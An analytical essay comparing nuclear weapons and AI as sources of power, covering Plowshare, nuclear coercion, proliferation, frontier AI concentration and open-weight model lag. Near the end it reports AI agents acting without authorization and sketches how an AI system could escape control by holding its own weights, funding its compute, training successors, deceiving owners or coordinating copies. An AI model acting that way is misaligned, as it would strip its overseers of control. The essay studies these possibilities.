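The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since. Historians still disagree about how much the bombs did to end the fighting, because the Soviet Union declared war on Japan the same week.

According to *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (American Affairs, 2025), eighty years of disuse suggest that nuclear weapons are useless in both war and diplomacy. Its evidence includes a study of small battlefield nuclear weapons commissioned by Colin Powell, the most senior American officer during the Gulf War of 1991. Powell learned that it would take a considerable number of them to seriously damage one armoured division spread out in the desert.

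Calling nuclear weapons "useless" goes too far if they have deterred attacks. The article argues that Moscow never meant to invade Western Europe, which is hard to prove. Its examples of attacks on nuclear states are better evidence, but nuclear weapons may still deter an attack on a country's heartland. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, when many people believed it had the bomb, but they were fighting mainly for land that Israel had taken from them in 1967. Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 although Britain had nuclear weapons, but the islands are about 8,000 miles from London.

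### Harbours, gas wells and power stations

Weapons scientists tried hard to find peaceful uses for nuclear explosions. In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission set up the Plowshare programme for this purpose. The physicist Edward Teller and his colleagues at the Livermore weapons laboratory in California wanted to dig canals and harbours, and the programme's planners also considered cutting railways through mountains and freeing natural gas from dense rock. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Plowshare Program* reports 27 tests, with 35 detonations, between December 1961 and May 1973.

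All but four of the tests took place at the government's test site in Nevada. The best-known project, Chariot, would have used five explosions to make a harbour and a channel at Cape Thompson in Alaska. The largest was to be 200 kilotons, more than ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. After several years of field studies and growing concern about the environment, the commission cancelled the project.

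Extracting natural gas was the most promising civilian use of nuclear explosions. Energy companies joined the government in three tests in New Mexico and Colorado, and the explosions did make gas flow more easily. By 1974 the work had cost about $82 million, and planners estimated that even 25 years of production would recover only 15 to 40 percent of that. The gas might also contain tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. Engineers were developing hydraulic fracturing as an alternative, and the programme ended in 1975.

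The Soviet Union went much further. *The Soviet Program for Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Explosions* (2000) lists 122 explosions between 1965 and 1988 that tested about 13 applications. More than half were used either to send seismic waves deep into the earth to map its crust or to hollow out caverns in salt to store gas condensate, a liquid that comes up with natural gas. Both uses became widespread, so the programme was at least partly successful. Other applications did not catch on. In 1979, for example, engineers set off a small device in a Ukrainian coal mine to reduce dangerous bursts of rock and methane, but never repeated the experiment in another mine.

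Even a cheap and clean nuclear explosive would have been hard to use widely. A peaceful device worked much like a weapon, so the Atomic Energy Commission ran Plowshare under secrecy rules to keep the designs from the companies that were supposed to use the explosives. Test-ban negotiators faced a related problem, because a country could learn how to improve its weapons from an explosion that it called peaceful. The World Nuclear Association's *Peaceful Nuclear Explosions* notes that the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty will prohibit all peaceful nuclear explosions if it enters into force.

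Nuclear power stations use the same physics as nuclear weapons, but a reactor keeps the chain reaction at a steady rate and uses the heat to drive turbines. The physicist Enrico Fermi's team ran the first reactor in Chicago in 1942, before anyone had built a nuclear weapon, so reactors did not develop from the bomb. The World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* puts nuclear power's share of the world's electricity at 9 percent, down from about 17 percent in the mid-1990s. Nuclear output is at a record high, but total electricity supply has grown faster. Customers can use nuclear electricity for anything that runs on electricity, as they can electricity from coal or wind. This wide range of uses comes from electricity itself, and a country with nuclear power stations but no warheads has all of them.

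### Whether an arsenal wins other disputes

A weapon with one function could still give its owner broad influence if other countries feared it enough to give way on trade, borders or hostages. The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann tested this in *Standoffs*, a chapter of their 2017 book *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy*. They studied compellent threats, in which one state demands that another change something and threatens force if it refuses. In a deterrent threat, a state warns another not to act.

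Sechser had collected 210 such episodes from 1918 to 2001. Some involved several threatening states, so there were 242 pairs of challenger and target. The challenger had nuclear weapons in 49 of those pairs. A threat counted as a success only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force. The statistical model controlled for conventional military strength, the stakes, earlier conflict between the two states and shows of force during the crisis.

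| Measure | Nuclear challengers | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Threats that succeeded | 20% | 32% of non-nuclear challengers' threats |
| Threats that succeeded when only the challenger had nuclear weapons | 16% | 33% of all other threats |
| Predicted success, other factors equal | 29% | 41% for non-nuclear challengers |
| Shows of force during the crisis | 78% | 74% for non-nuclear challengers |

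Sechser and Fuhrmann claim only that the bomb doesn't make threats more effective. The gap in predicted success was not statistically significant, so they don't claim that it makes threats less effective. They argue that a nuclear strike would ruin a disputed territory instead of capturing it, and would bring a huge international backlash. Since the challenger's survival is rarely at stake, the target doubts that the strike will come. The American threats that failed include demands that North Korea release the crew of the USS *Pueblo* in 1968 and that Iran free the embassy hostages in 1979. Both targets could have complied with little harm to their own security.

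The political scientist Matthew Kroenig (2013) criticized an earlier version of the study, *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann 2013). Using a standard database of international crises, he had found that states with more warheads than their opponents won more often. He argued that such a state has less to lose in a nuclear war and can therefore run a greater risk of one. He also thought Sechser's data must be faulty, because some of the statistical models implied that militarily weaker states made more successful threats.

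That odd result may arise because weak states threaten only when they expect to win. Kroenig's own data have a more basic problem. According to Sechser and Fuhrmann, about 85 percent of the crises in the database he used contain no coercive threat. The database records the 1964 rescue of hostages in the Congo as an American victory over the Soviet Union, though the United States had demanded nothing from the Soviets.

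Kyle Beardsley, whose own research had found an advantage for nuclear states, raised a better objection in *Roundtable XI-15* (Trager, Beardsley and colleagues, 2020), a set of reviews of the book. A stronger state may ask for more, so it could fail as often as a weak state while gaining more from each success. Sechser and Fuhrmann's data are a partial answer, since 51 percent of nuclear challengers' demands concerned territory or leadership, against 72 percent for other challengers. But these categories are crude, grouping a demand for a border post with a demand for a province. Beardsley also pointed out that failing to find an effect does not prove there is none, and only ten of the successful threats came from nuclear states.

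Most of these threats were not nuclear. In *Compelling with the Bomb*, Downes and Glaser (2024) found only ten cases since 1945 in which a state demanded a change and threatened, openly or tacitly, to use a nuclear weapon. They judged that three had plausibly worked: the American threat to Japan in 1945, the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, and the second of two Soviet threats to China in 1969. They argue that such threats can succeed if the challenger has a very large interest at stake or if the threat takes the target by surprise. The success rate of three in ten is close to that of non-nuclear challengers, though ten cases are too few for a firm comparison.

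Nuclear weapons therefore seem to have affected a few extreme confrontations without giving their owners a general advantage in getting their way. This fits Mann's claim that the bomb reduced usable military power. The evidence covers demands on other states, not how well an arsenal deters attack or what allies concede in return for protection.

### AI under each of the four sources

The argument that AI can be used widely starts with how people exercise power. *The Machinery of Power*, an unpublished paper by Shevlane and Dafoe (2021), defines power much as Mann does and describes four common ways of exercising it: restricting what people can do, rewarding or punishing them, instructing them, and persuading them. Each requires someone to collect information, decide what it means and act on that decision. AI can help most with the second step, deciding what the information means.

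Earlier machines did part of this work. The United States government took seven years to tabulate its 1880 census, but only two to tabulate the more complicated 1890 census with punched-card machines. Those machines could sort only what a clerk had punched into a card. AI can also work with speech, photographs and ordinary prose, so it can help with many more decisions. Shevlane and Dafoe argued from what AI could do in principle, and researchers have since measured some of its uses under each of Mann's sources of social power.

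**Ideological power.** *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donations matter because people often agree with an argument without acting on it. But Mann's ideological power also depends on shared beliefs and rituals that hold people together for years, as in a church, and a persuasive conversation falls far short of that.

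**Economic power.** In McKinsey's 2026 survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, so the flat profit figure is more believable than the rise in adoption.

**Military power.** Britain's AI Security Institute tested how well OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could carry out cyberattacks. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the model completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on, in 29.2 percent of simulated runs. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent. The testers used a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off.

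Nobody had asked for these attacks, and the targets were outside the limits of the task, so the result is evidence of dangerous ability more than of military usefulness. A commander needs a weapon that hits the chosen target and leaves others alone. Mann defines military power by lethal violence, and cyberattacks seldom kill. Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, argues that future general AI would be an information technology that could have a military effect only through hardware or infrastructure such as fighter jets, pipelines and water plants.

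**Political power.** In the last three months of 2024, 20,000 British civil servants tried Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, and estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own trial and found no clear evidence that the time saved made staff more productive. Drafting emails faster is a modest gain, but what Mann calls infrastructural power has often relied on modest techniques such as files, forms and standard weights.

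Only the British cyber test compared a model with an older one, and none of the four studies measured how much power anyone gained. They do support the limited claim that the same kind of system can help a charity, a company, an attacker and a ministry, a much wider range of users than nuclear explosives have ever had.

### General-purpose technologies

Economists judge a technology's breadth by whether it is general-purpose, meaning that it is widely used, steadily improves and leads to further inventions. The idea comes from a 1995 paper by Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg. The usual examples are steam power and electricity.

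Nuclear explosives meet only the second condition well. Designers made warheads smaller and more powerful for decades, and Plowshare's engineers worked on cleaner explosives for digging. But almost no industry used nuclear explosives, and they led mostly to better warheads, missiles and ways of detecting tests. Reactors come somewhat closer to meeting all the conditions. They generate electricity, drive submarines and produce isotopes for hospitals, but most industries use them only as one source of electricity.

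AI does better on all three conditions, though the evidence is uneven. McKinsey's figures show wide adoption among large companies but weak profits from it. Weak profits now do not rule out large effects later, as electricity in factories showed. The models are clearly improving, including at things their makers do not want them to do. The best early evidence that AI leads to further invention is the code it writes at AI companies.

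### Why breadth does not make a source of power

The argument from breadth is that AI contributes to ideological, economic, military and political power, so it cannot belong to any one of them and must be something separate. Shevlane and Dafoe come close to the first half of this argument when they call AI a "general-purpose power technology", one that changes how people exercise power in many different settings. But they also put writing, computers, cameras, walls, doors and locks in the same category.

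Wide use is not enough to make a technology, including AI, a source of social power. The clearest example is writing, which Mann treated as a technique that groups of every kind could use. Electricity also reached factories, armies, government offices and broadcasters, but neither writing nor electricity is on Mann's list of sources.

Wide use may even make a technology less likely to pass the networks test for a separate source of social power. When everyone adopts a technology, its users have little in common except the technology. A bishop and a grain merchant could both read, but reading did not give them a common leader or purpose.

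A paper published by the Knight First Amendment Institute challenges this comparison with writing. It groups large language models, the systems behind chatbots, with markets, bureaucracies and democracy as "social technologies", which reorganise relationships among people. All of them condense large amounts of information into a form people can act on, as a price sums up what many buyers and sellers know. Markets and bureaucracies are close to what Mann means by economic and political organisation. If AI were comparable to them, it might have distinct organisational means after all.

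For now, the comparison works better for information than for organisation. A bureaucracy has officials with duties, superiors and careers, and a market has owners who can enforce contracts. According to the paper, a language model creates a relationship between its users and the people whose writing it was trained on. But those writers mostly do not know who the users are, and neither side can ask anything of the other. A library creates much the same relationship between writers and readers. The comparison would be much stronger if people got their jobs, instructions and pay through AI systems that dealt with each other directly.

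### A lever on all four sources

A better argument for AI's importance is that a few suppliers could control it. Writing and electricity came into broad use partly because so many people could use them on their own terms. But if companies, armies, ministries and churches all came to depend on AI that only one or two organisations could supply, those suppliers could put pressure on the holders of all four kinds of power at once.

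Oil offers a partial precedent. In October 1973 Arab producers cut their output and stopped selling to the United States and the Netherlands because both supported Israel. Oil prices roughly quadrupled within months, and Japan, which imported nearly all its oil, publicly moved towards the Arab position. The United States continued to support Israel. The producers' influence extended well beyond the economy, but Mann could easily classify it as economic power that governments used for a political purpose.

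An AI developer can influence its customers through the product itself, which an oil producer cannot do. It can shape the recommendations a bank receives, the drafts a minister uses or the answers a voter gets. One change in training could affect all these customers at the same time, and they might not notice. A threat to withhold AI would also be more credible than a threat of a nuclear strike, because carrying it out would cost the supplier little more than lost sales. The doubts that Sechser and Fuhrmann found about the credibility of nuclear threats would therefore largely not apply.

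This still would not automatically create a fifth source of power. A company's leverage as a supplier comes first from ownership, and a government's comes first from the state. But a supplier whose systems already did the work of clerks, analysts and propagandists would need much less new organisation to turn one kind of power into another, so Mann's distinctions between the four sources would be harder to apply to it than to an oil company.

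A supplier's power over its customers depends on how few suppliers there are and how hard it is to switch. In 1932 eight holding companies controlled nearly three-quarters of the privately owned electricity industry in the United States, and most customers had no other supplier. Congress passed a law in 1935 to break up the largest groups. A ministry that can move its work to a rival AI model within a week has much less to fear from its supplier than those customers had.

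## Who can build and hold each technology

An organization can hold a technology in three ways: by building it, by possessing a working copy, or by using it with the owner's permission. These leave it dependent on other people to very different degrees. A company that trained an AI model can train a better one next year. A bank that runs a downloaded copy of that model on its own computers can go on using it even if the company goes out of business. A ministry that subscribes to an AI service loses access on the day its supplier ends the contract.

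The United States builds its own nuclear warheads, while West German crews trained to use American ones with American permission. States very rarely possess nuclear weapons they did not build. Ukraine came closest when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, leaving well over a thousand long-range warheads on its territory. But Ukraine could not use them independently because Moscow controlled the launch codes, and by 1996 it had sent them all to Russia.

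A state can also combine two of these approaches. Britain builds warheads for its submarines. It also plans to buy 12 aircraft that can carry American nuclear bombs, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

The same distinctions appear in the 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. In Article I (text from UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office), the nuclear powers promise not to hand over weapons, not to hand over control of them, and not to help non-nuclear states make their own.

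### Factories before bombs

The first atomic bombs were mostly an industrial achievement. J. Robert Oppenheimer, director of Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed them, told Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb." *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) puts the project's cost at $1.89 billion up to the end of 1945, or about $30 billion in 2012 prices. About 80 percent went on the plants that produced fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and 4 percent went on Los Alamos.

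The Manhattan Project employed 125,310 people at its peak in 1944, but Wellerstein (2013) argues in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* that this figure is misleading because so many workers came and went. About a fifth of the construction workers at Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington state, left every month. He estimates that the project had hired roughly 485,000 people by August 1945, or one American in 250. He assumes a steady rate of turnover and counts anyone hired twice as two people, so the true number was probably somewhat lower. Estimates for the Soviet project are around 600,000.

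The Brookings Institution puts the average cost of the four bombs the Manhattan Project had made by the end of the war at $5 billion each in 1996 dollars. A fifth would have cost far less, since nearly three-quarters of the money had gone on building the plants and buying equipment. A country needed such plants to make even one bomb, but once it had them it could keep making more. Germany was never close to a bomb because it never moved from the laboratory to industrial production, though Wellerstein thinks its physicists were not very far behind in their understanding.

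### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory in California began to test how much of the difficulty lay in the design. France had become the fourth nuclear state in 1960, and American analysts were worrying about an unknown "Nth country" that might come next. The laboratory took physicists with recent doctorates and no experience of weapons work, and asked them to design a bomb that would give a small country some weight in foreign affairs. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute in Washington that has published the surviving records, describes how the experiment worked:

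- The designers could read only unclassified publications, though they could use the laboratory's computers.
- A committee of experienced staff supervised them, but only in writing, so that nobody could give away a secret with a raised eyebrow.
- When they wanted to test the finished design, the test was hypothetical.

Three men worked on the design, two at a time, for a total of about three man-years. They chose a plutonium bomb, partly because it was the more interesting problem. Two reviewers remarked that the government of a real Nth country might care more about quick results. The designers finished in 1967 and then gave secret briefings around Washington without knowing whether their bomb would have worked. James Frank, a veteran weapons designer at Livermore, later told them that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", about the size of the one at Hiroshima. The bomb was too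 big for a missile but would have fitted in a truck or an aircraft.

So something other than secrecy about the basic design kept the number of nuclear states low. The designers had one great advantage over the wartime scientists because they knew a bomb was possible. The experiment left out plutonium production but estimated its cost. A plant that could produce enough plutonium for five to ten weapons a year would have cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, with a staff of several hundred. That was much cheaper than the Manhattan Project, but only a government could realistically have built such a plant without anyone stopping it.

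The experiment does not show that any three physicists could do the same. Frank said these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. He also thought that even stolen blueprints would convey only basic facts, because building a weapon takes practical skills that people learn by working beside experienced colleagues. The three physicists did not have to machine any parts or make a detonator work, and they saw no way to produce a credible hydrogen bomb without a real test. Knowledge was therefore still a barrier, though a smaller one than fissile material.

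### Nine nuclear states

The first five states to test a nuclear weapon took 19 years between them.

| State | First test | Years after the American test |
|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | – |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | 4 |
| Britain | October 1952 | 7 |
| France | February 1960 | 15 |
| China | October 1964 | 19 |

India first tested a nuclear device in 1974, Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Israel has never acknowledged its weapons. Russia and the United States own about 83 percent of the warheads available for use, according to SIPRI. In 1963 President Kennedy warned of a world with 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. There are nine today, not counting South Africa, which built six bombs and then dismantled them.

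Access to fissile material only partly explains which countries have nuclear weapons. Japan owns more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium from its civilian reactors, most of it stored in Britain and France, and could almost certainly build a bomb. It has chosen not to, partly because it relies on American protection. West Germany, Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan could also have gone further toward a bomb than they did. The difficulty of getting fissile material kept out poor countries and private groups. For rich countries, it mainly made building a bomb slow, expensive and easy to notice, which gave their allies time to talk them out of it.

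The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognises only states that tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states. These are the five in the table, and they promise to work towards disarmament. The other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections, and in return they keep the right to civilian nuclear power. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

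The International Atomic Energy Agency checks the promise through something close to an audit. A government declares what nuclear material it has and where, and inspectors visit to count and measure the material and compare the result with the accounts. They also seal containers, leave cameras running between visits, and wipe surfaces for traces of undeclared material. The method works because uranium and plutonium are physical substances that a plant can weigh, and because producing them takes large sites.

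An audit of declared material can miss a secret plant. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a hidden weapons programme alongside its declared nuclear activities. Many states have since signed an additional protocol that gives inspectors access to more places at short notice. By June 2025, according to the IAEA, 191 states had inspection agreements in force and 144 of them also had an additional protocol. Countries with very little nuclear material have lighter arrangements. The agency's board judged the original version of these to be a weakness in 2005, but an IAEA report on its work in 2024 listed 15 states that still used it.

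The Non-Proliferation Treaty is under strain. Its 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document, and SIPRI reports that several European governments now want French or British nuclear protection as well as American. But these governments mostly want permitted use or a promise of protection, and none has announced that it will build a bomb.

### The companies that build frontier models

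Only a few companies build the most capable AI models. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its table of late May 2026, the four developers with the highest-scoring models were OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, all American companies. Their best models scored between 155 and 159, with overlapping margins of error. The highest-scoring model from outside the United States, Kimi K2.6 from the Chinese company Moonshot, was released in April and scored 152.

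Money and chips limit how many organisations can build advanced AI. Training a frontier model requires running thousands of specialised processors for weeks or months. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. Nvidia designs most of the processors, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures most of them. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. The United States has restricted exports of the best chips to China since 2022.

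Chips are the closest thing AI has to fissile material, as Horowitz and Kahn wrote, but the comparison has limits. A warhead ties up its plutonium for as long as it exists, while a processor can train one model after another. Anyone with enough money can rent processors by the hour from a cloud company. Physics more or less fixes the amount of plutonium a bomb needs, whereas the amount of computation needed to reach a given level of AI has been falling quickly.

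Epoch AI's estimates for four models show how quickly. The unit is a trillion trillion operations, meaning single steps of arithmetic.

| Model | Developer | Released | Training computation | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 21 | 126 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 500 (speculative) | 147 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 66 (speculative) | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148 |

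If the figures are about right, Moonshot built a far better model than GPT-4 with less than a third of the computation, and came close to GPT-5's score with about a tenth. But some of this saving may depend on other companies' work. A later developer can train its model partly on an earlier model's answers and knows which methods succeeded, an advantage Livermore's three physicists also had.

Costs show the same trend. DeepSeek, another Chinese company, reported that the final training run of its V3 model in 2024 cost about $5.6 million, not counting earlier experiments. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that DeepSeek's next model, R1, rivalled OpenAI's o1 at about a thirtieth of the cost, and that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics processor match the best models of a year earlier or less. The leading companies keep using more computation, so the best models are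 becoming more expensive to build even as it becomes cheap to match last year's.

### Copying the finished product

A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an answer. A company can keep the weights on its own computers and sell access, so customers can use the model only with the company's permission. Or it can publish the weights, making the model "open-weight", and then anyone who downloads the file has a working copy.

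The wartime spy Klaus Fuchs gave Moscow a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, but the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and factories before it could test one in 1949. A thief who copied the weights of a frontier model would have the finished product and would not need to understand how it worked, because the file already contains the results of training. By contrast, Frank argued that blueprints leave out most of what a bomb-maker knows.

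Running the copy still takes expensive hardware. Kimi K3, which Moonshot published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to the investor Tomasz Tunguz. At one byte each, they would fit on an ordinary hard drive, but answering questions at a useful speed would take about twenty top-end processors, which together cost several hundred thousand dollars. Most households could not afford that, but a university, a medium-sized company or a well-funded criminal group could, and any of them could also rent the machines.

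Having one's own copy of an AI model matters when the provider might cut off access. In July 2024 OpenAI began blocking access to its service from China, and Chinese companies competed to take over its customers. A customer with its own copy of the model would not have had to switch. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download, used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to help defend itself during a security breach in 2026. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic, Papadatos, replies that ransomware gangs can change their tactics within a week, which hospitals cannot do.

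Owners who sell access to an AI model can refuse a request, close an account or correct a fault for everyone at once. Once they publish the model's weights, they lose these powers over the copies people have downloaded. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* notes that users can easily get around the safeguards in open models, since no one controls access to them.

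Inspectors could not count those copies either. Charles Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, argues that the components of AI weapons, including chips and open models, are already widespread and easy to hide, and that reliable verification is nearly impossible. He is probably right about models. Large data centres are harder to conceal because they use as much electricity as a town, so inspections could in principle cover the building of new frontier models, though not the possession of old ones. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of some closed frontier models, but The Next Web says it reportedly does not cover open ones.

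### How far open models lag behind

Open models are usually somewhat worse than the best closed ones. Researchers often measure this lag by how long ago the best closed models were as capable as the best open model is now. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January. The gap in score was 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Newer estimates of how far open models lag are longer, though they cover narrower skills. In September 2026, Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a test of furniture assembly from photographs, and in October it found one of six to seven months on cyber tasks. In July, the British AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated four to seven months for cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for earlier open models. The American government's testing body, CAISI, judged in 2026 that GLM-5.2 was probably the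 most capable open model in cyber tasks when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

These results are mixed on whether the gap is closing. AISI found that it narrowed, while Epoch AI's general estimate rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, a change small enough to be noise. A gap of four to seven months is a fair summary for 2026.

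### Forty-nine months and four months

AISI's tests allow a direct comparison with the bomb because they compare specific open and closed models. The open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on short cyber tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On longer exercises, where a model must work through a simulated network, it matched only Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025.

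| | First to have it | First to match it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | United States, 16 July 1945 | Soviet Union, 29 August 1949 | 49 months |
| AI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 months |
| AI, longer cyber exercises | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 7 months |

The nuclear gap was therefore about twelve times as long on the first measure and seven times as long on the second. The arithmetic is correct, but the two gaps measure different things.

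The Soviet test of 1949 added one nuclear state, whereas the release of GLM-5.2 let anyone download the model. No state has offered warheads to the public, so the gap between first possession and public release has lasted more than eighty years for nuclear weapons and is still open. The fairer comparison with 1949 would be the time it takes a second company to build a model as good as the first. Among the American companies this is now a matter of weeks. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro came out between February and April 2026 and scored within a point of each other on Epoch AI's index.

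Being second also has different consequences for the two technologies. Horowitz and Kahn pointed out that one crude warhead changes how other countries treat its owner. The United States had well over a hundred bombs by the end of 1949, but the Soviet Union's first test that year still ended the American monopoly and alarmed Washington. By the time an open model matches last February's best, the leading models have improved, and on cyber tasks they improved a lot. AISI described the two closed models it tested in April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, as among the largest jumps it had seen. A four-month lag could matter a great deal if AI's effects depend mainly on competition, where a better attacker beats a slightly worse defender. If some fixed level of ability is enough to do serious harm, the lag only gives defenders time to prepare.

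The starting dates for measuring the lag differ too. The date of the first American test is also the date the United States had a bomb. A company may work with a model internally before releasing it, so counting from the release understates the company's lead.

The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones depends on companies continuing to publish their models, which they do because it suits their business. The Soviet government, by contrast, was going to build a bomb if it could. Some companies have already become less open. Meta, which gave away its Llama models, offered Muse Spark in April 2026 only as a service, and Alibaba did the same with Qwen 3.6 Plus. If the Chinese companies stopped publishing, the lag would start to grow at once. The models already published would stay in circulation, though, whereas South Africa was able to dismantle its bombs.

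Holding a copy of an AI model is also a matter of degree in a way that holding a bomb is not. A ministry with one rack of processors and a company with several hundred thousand processors may have the same model, but the company can run far more copies of it at once. Ferguson argues from drone warfare that AI strongly favours major powers over smaller rivals because they can afford the factories and data centres, though he expects many middling countries to acquire significant forces. He overstates how settled this is. Ukraine's success against a much larger enemy counts against his argument, and he attributes it to Russian incompetence. His basic point still seems right, because spreading a model's weights lets more people use AI, but only those who own many chips can use it at large scale.

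### Whether an AI system could be a holder

A warhead has no goals of its own and cannot accept, refuse or bargain over an order. The nuclear powers probably came closest to handing a decision to a machine with Perimeter, a Soviet system from the 1980s that could pass on launch orders if an attack had killed the country's leaders. Accounts differ on how automatic it was, but even if it was fully automatic, it would have carried out a rule that Soviet leaders had written.

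AI agents, by contrast, choose many of their own steps. If a company asks an agent to cut costs, the agent may compare suppliers, write to them and cancel a contract, taking business away from a supplier. By Mann's definition, that is an exercise of power. A bailiff also exercises power when he evicts a tenant, but the power belongs to the court that sent him. An AI system would hold power itself only if it could keep that power when its owner wanted it back.

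In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported cases in which their AI agents acted without authorization. These cases are evidence that an owner's permission does not fully determine what an agent does. They are weaker evidence that agents hold power, because the agents broke rules but the companies could still stop them.

The three ways of holding a technology also apply when the holder is an AI system. AI agents already have permitted use of email accounts, computers and sometimes money. A system would possess the technology if it controlled a copy of its own weights and the processors to run it, and could pay for the electricity. It could build the technology if it could train its successor without needing people to supply the chips or approve the work. No AI system is known to support itself in this way, and at each step a system would need property owners to cooperate or would have to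 deceive them.

The law would do little to stop a system that got that far. The rulers of medieval Egypt bought boys as slaves and trained them as soldiers, known as Mamluks. In 1250 these soldiers killed the sultan, and they and their successors ruled the country for more than 250 years. They could do so because they had lived and trained together, were loyal to one another, and made up the best part of the army. In Mann's terms, they already had an organisation with its own network, and their legal status changed afterwards.

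An AI system might also be hardest to remove from an army. Ferguson expects AI to plan and manage battles and eventually whole wars, because people cannot react fast enough to thousands of drones. This is a forecast by a writer who wants Western governments to spend more on such systems. If it came true, generals would formally own the system and could still switch it off, but doing so might mean losing the battle, so they would have little practical choice about following its advice.

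It is also unclear what would count as one holder. Thousands of organisations may run copies of the same model, and each copy follows the instructions of whoever runs it. During an attack, copies of one open model could work for both the attacker and the defender. Copies from the same training may share habits and faults, but that alone doesn't make them a single actor. For AI to hold power in Mann's sense, many copies would have to coordinate over a long period for purposes that their users had not given them. Open weights make such a holder less likely, because many different people direct the copies, but they would also make it much harder to shut down if it appeared.

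## Whether the state keeps its monopoly

A state can hold Weber's monopoly of legitimate force even when people outside the government are armed. In his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, he said that others may use violence only as far as the state permits it. Private security guards outnumber police officers in the United States, but they don't break this monopoly, because the law limits what they may do and officials can withdraw their licences.

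A state can have a monopoly on legitimate force without exclusive control of a technology, or the reverse. The United States has a fairly secure hold on legitimate force, yet private companies build its fighter aircraft and its citizens own more guns than there are people in the country. In early 2009, Pakistan's government controlled every nuclear weapon in the country, but the Taliban ran the Swat valley, a few hours' drive from the capital.

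Private ownership of AI does not by itself threaten the state's monopoly of force, but it would if the owners could decide how the state uses force or could use force themselves without its permission.

### How the American government came to own the bomb

The American government already owned the bomb when Congress wrote a law about it. The Manhattan Project had paid for the plants and bought the uranium. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 passed all of this to a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, and kept private owners out:

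- The commission owned all the fissile material in the country, and nobody else could own any.
- It also owned the plants that made fissile material, apart from small research facilities.
- Inventors could not patent anything that was useful only for making fissile material or weapons.
- Information about weapons, fissile material and nuclear power became "restricted data". On the government's reading, such information was secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even a private citizen who had never seen an official file.

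In 1979 a federal judge used the secrecy rule to stop a small magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had worked it out from unclassified sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court decided whether the rule was constitutional.

The law had less effect on other states. It ended wartime cooperation with Britain, whose government decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb.

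Congress gave up part of the monopoly in 1954, though weapons stayed with the state. The Eisenhower administration wanted American companies to lead the world in nuclear power, and a new Atomic Energy Act let them build and own reactors under licence. The commission still owned the fuel and leased it to them until a 1964 law allowed private ownership.

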